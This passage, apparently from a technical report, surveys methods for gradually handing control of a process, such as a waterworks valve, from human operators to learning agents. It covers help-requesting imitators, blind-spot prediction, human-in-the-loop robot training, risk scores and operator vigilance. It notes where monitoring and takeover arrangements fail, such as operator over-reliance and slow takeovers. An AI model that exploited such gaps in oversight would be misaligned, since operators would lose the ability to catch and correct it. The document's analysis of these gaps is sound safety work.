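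This approach relies on assumptions about the operator. Her true policy must be on the list of models, which may be infinite but must be countable. If it is missing, the models may agree on a wrong action, and the program will not ask for her help. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the starting weight of her true policy. Engineers have to estimate this weight because nobody knows that policy. The operator must also be ready to act whenever the program asks. Each model predicts her actions from a history that the program shares, so the guarantee does not cover cases where she acts on information the program lacks, such as the sound of a pump that only she can hear.

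Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The program had about half a million models and ran 20 times for 32,768 steps each. It requested help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. A client needs a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, or about 12,300 per run, so the program made about 96% of the recommendations without help.

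Real operators are much harder to list. Engineers can instead train several clones of the operator and call the operator when the clones disagree, but the proof does not cover this method.

### Predicting where each of them fails

Calling the operator helps only if she handles the situation better than the agent. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, train one program to predict the agent's *blind spots* and another to predict the person's. A blind spot is a set of situations in which someone makes the same costly mistake repeatedly. The agent acts if

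$$p_{\text{agent}}\le p_{\text{human}}$$

where each p is the estimated probability that the current situation is in that party's blind spot.

The method has no record of who was right, so it learns from disagreements between the person and the agent. It assumes that the agent is nearly perfect in the simulator where it trained. If the person's predicted action there would lose much more reward than the agent's, the method marks a human blind spot. It also uses the person's demonstrations to identify features that influence her actions but that the agent has learned to ignore. If the two disagree when such a feature is present, the method marks an agent blind spot. At the waterworks, the feature might be a signal from a vibration sensor that the agent had no reason to use in training.

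Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this on a game of catching fruit and on simulated motorway driving. In the driving test, the agent had never encountered ambulances, and the program standing in for the human had never encountered lorries. Sharing control earned almost as much reward as the best possible division and far more than either earned alone. The method depended on discarding irrelevant features. Without that step, the method treated the red trees in the new environment as a sign of danger and always gave control to the simulated human.

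The method does not handle situations where the agent and the human are both likely to fail. If the agent's probability of failure is 0.8 and the human's is 0.9, the rule still puts the agent in control. A plant needs a third option for these cases, such as closing the inlet and calling an engineer.

### Training while a person stands ready to take over

Robotics researchers often skip the silent stage and let the agent act and learn while a person stands by to correct it. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system of this kind that later studies often use as a comparison. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) presents PVP4Real, a method for robots that move among people. *SHaRe-RL*, the method for industrial assembly described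 earlier, builds on the same approach as HIL-SERL.

| Method | Tasks | Training time | Success afterwards | Operator's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Assembling a motherboard, a shelf and a timing belt, flipping an object in a pan, and others | 1 to 2.5 hours | Nearly 100% on almost all tasks | Usually 20 to 30 demonstrations, then corrections |
| PVP4Real | Driving along a corridor and following a person | 15 minutes | 80% to 100%, depending on the test | About 7 minutes of supervision |
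| SHaRe-RL | Inserting an industrial connector with 0.2 to 0.4 mm of clearance | 3 hours | 20 out of 20 trials | 20 demonstrations, then corrections that fell to zero |

HIL-SERL learns from equal amounts of demonstration data and data from its own training. Its reward comes from a success detector, and a person can take over at any moment with a hand controller to correct it. On average, its success rate was about twice that of imitation learning with the same amount of human data, and it finished tasks 1.8 times as fast. Luo and colleagues found these corrections crucial for the harder tasks.

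PVP4Real uses no reward. It learns from takeovers, like the driving method of Li, Peng and Zhou described earlier. It assigns a target value of 1 to the person's action and −1 to the rejected one, then spreads these values to other states with an update like that of Q-learning. Peng and colleagues compared it with a clone trained on a similar amount of human data. PVP4Real drove straight down an empty corridor in every trial, and the clone did so in 25%. When a person turned sharply, which nobody had demonstrated, a four-legged robot trained with PVP4Real followed in all 20 trials and the clone in none.

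SHaRe-RL limits learning to the difficult last part of the insertion and uses ordinary programmed movements for the rest. The finished agent succeeded in all 20 trials and took 3.5 seconds, compared with 4.5 for a human expert. Without corrections during training, the success rate was 45%, and HIL-SERL reached 65% on the same task. But 20 successes in 20 trials are still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 14%, and the experiment included only two training runs.

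All three methods give up the main protection of silent learning, and what remains differs:

- **HIL-SERL** relies on the person and on a robot controller designed to tolerate random actions. If both miss a mistake, the robot may damage itself or the parts.
- **PVP4Real** relies mainly on the person to prevent collisions. People walked into the robot's path during training so that it could learn to stop, and even the trained robot failed 15% of its trials with fixed obstacles.
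- **SHaRe-RL** also has the force limit mentioned earlier. In a test against a rigid stop, the force settled near 5 newtons in about 0.3 seconds, even though the command was for 20. This prevents the robot from pressing too hard, but not from making other mistakes.

At the waterworks, an agent trained this way might open the valve at high just to explore. The operator would have less than one step to react, so safety would depend mostly on the cut-out.

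### Automating the corrections

These methods need a skilled person's attention throughout training, and several projects in 2026 tried to reduce that work. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses the operator's corrections to shape the agent's value estimates for similar actions, so the agent learns more from each one. Other projects replace most of the operator's corrections with software.

In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) began by observing when people step in during HIL-SERL training. People commonly stepped in when wrong Q-values kept sending the robot away from its target, when it moved back and forth around one spot, and when it was about to hit an obstacle.

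The AutoSERL system uses a single recorded demonstration to correct the robot. If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from the recorded path, the software can guide it back to within 5 millimetres. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the software moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. After 8 to 45 minutes of training, the agent succeeded in all 50 trials of each of six tasks, including inserting plugs, hanging up objects and opening a drawer. On the three hanging tasks, it took 25 to 35 minutes to reach this level, compared with 48 to 70 minutes for HIL-SERL.

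AutoSERL also switches off all guidance for the rest of training once the robot completes a run with fewer than ten corrections. This helped in the drawer task, where performance eventually declined if the guidance stayed on. However, the rule is a weak safety test, because an agent that succeeds only half the time could pass on its first attempt, and the software does not restore guidance if the agent gets worse.

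*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) raises and lowers the amount of help within a single training run, much like promotion and demotion between stages. A scheduler chooses among the learning agent, a controller that returns the robot to a demonstrated path, and a program that carries out the steps of the task. To stop the scheduler from always choosing the controller or the program, the system regularly leaves the agent to act alone for a short period. The agent passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Several passes in a row lengthen the next period alone, and a dangerous deviation shortens it.

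Lin and colleagues compared four systems on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel:

| Method | Average success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene, an earlier version whose corrections do not adapt | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

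Training with UniIntervene++ took 29 to 131 minutes per task. In the longest task, moving a ring, the agent's share of control rose from 36% to 91% while its success rate rose from 0% to 88%. The low figure for human control can mislead, because helpers or people controlled 56% of the training steps overall and a person still had to be present to prevent accidents. When the researchers removed the program that carries out the steps of the task, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. A company would therefore save operator time partly by writing more software beforehand.

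AutoSERL did worse here than in its own tests because one demonstration could not correct every kind of failure. For instance, after closing the gripper on nothing, the robot returned to the recorded path and carried on without the ring.

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a system called RAIL, which adjusts a car's actions according to a risk score. The score combines three warnings r, each between 0 and 1, for a mismatch between planned and actual steering, an approaching collision and unusual laser readings:

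$$\text{risk}=1-(1-0.3\,r_{\text{steering}})(1-0.4\,r_{\text{collision}})(1-0.3\,r_{\text{laser}})$$

Above a score of 0.3, the system mixes the agent's action with a safer one, such as braking, and a person can still override the result. Because of how the warnings are weighted, a steering or laser warning scores exactly 0.3 by itself even at full strength, so it does not cross the threshold unless another warning adds to it.

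In a driving simulator, RAIL reached its destination safely in 85% of test runs. During 30,000 training steps it collided or left the road 29 times, or about once per 1,000 steps, compared with about 28 times per 1,000 for a standard method without human help. Two earlier methods with human takeovers had almost the same number as RAIL, so the risk score added little to safety in ordinary training. The score helped more when the researchers injected false steering commands: people took over in 37% of runs, compared with 74% for the better of the two earlier methods. The 29 training accidents are acceptable in a simulator, but an agent in a real car would have caused none if it had only learned silently while a person drove.

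### How the operator's job changes

Once the agent controls the valve, the operator's main task is to notice when it goes wrong. She can watch all the time or wait for the system to call her. Xue and colleagues compared these arrangements with students who helped to train a simulated car. Participants rated their concentration and anxiety on scales up to 5:

| Arrangement | Steps that needed a person | Concentration | Anxiety | Trained car's success |
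|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person watches throughout (two methods) | 20,000 of 20,000 | 4.5 and 4.7 | 3.5 and 4.3 | 17% and 19% |
| Program calls the person | 7,900 of 20,000 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 40% |

People judged whether the program's earlier requests were justified, and the program learned from those judgements when to call. Sessions lasted no more than half an hour and nobody could get hurt, so the results do not show how people would respond after months in a control room.

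The lower concentration score comes with a slower takeover. An operator who has just been called first has to work out how the situation developed, which someone who had been watching would already know. If this took six seconds on the small test rig, where the level can change every two seconds, the agent would have to call three steps ahead, or the valve would have to stay in a safe position until the operator was ready. Engineers should measure this delay with surprise calls in a simulator, since people who expect a test respond faster.

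Over-reliance is a risk because an operator who sees hundreds of good proposals has little reason to check the next one carefully. If the agent makes a dangerous proposal once in 1,000 steps and she catches nine out of ten, a dangerous action reaches the valve once in 10,000 steps. If her checking declines until she catches only half, that rises to five times in 10,000 steps, although the agent has not changed. The plan therefore includes planted bad proposals in a simulator to reveal a decline in checking before a real mistake gets through. It also helps if the operator chooses her own action before she sees the agent's.

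The operator's skill fades as the agent takes over more of the work. If she now corrects a high level twice a shift, she would do so only once in 50 shifts if the agent handled 99% of cases, and the cases left to her would probably be the hardest. Cohen and colleagues' imitator has the same side effect, because it makes fewer requests as it learns. The operator can then still formally take back sole control, but she is out of practice.

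The waterworks could keep one shift in ten fully manual. The operator would then correct a high level about once every five shifts. Manual shifts also show how well she works without help and provide new records for the silent copy of the agent. They reduce the benefit of automation, so managers may be tempted to cancel them when the agent is doing well.

### Who answers for an error

Legal responsibility depends on the country, the industry and the contracts involved. Within a company, responsibility should follow the power to prevent the error:

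| Stage | Who answers for a bad valve movement | Who else may be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | The operator and the company, as before | The engineers, if the agent's equipment delayed the valve or revealed a proposal |
| Advisory | The operator, if she had the time and information to reject the proposal | The engineers and the manager who approved the display, if their tests should have caught the fault |
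| Limited control | The company and the manager who approved the handover | The operator, if she ignored a clear warning that left her time to act |
| Wider control | The company and the manager who approved the handover | The supplier, if the program or equipment was defective |

The third row is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the agent mistakenly opens the valve when the level is normal, and the level rises to high. An alarm sounds, but the valve stays open and the cut-out fails. The tank overflows two seconds later, and the operator reaches the controls four seconds after that. Nobody could have taken over in time, though a manager might blame her because she was officially supervising. The people who relied on her to react within two seconds are at fault, and so is whoever was responsible for the cut-out.

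To settle such cases, the log needs to show when the warning was given, when control was transferred and when the operator first acted. Systems that mix actions need more detailed logs, because the machine may make a movement that neither the person nor the agent chose. RAIL records which safety adjustment was active and how much influence it had. The company should agree on these responsibilities with the operators before each stage, and operators who think the takeover time is too short should be able to refuse to supervise.
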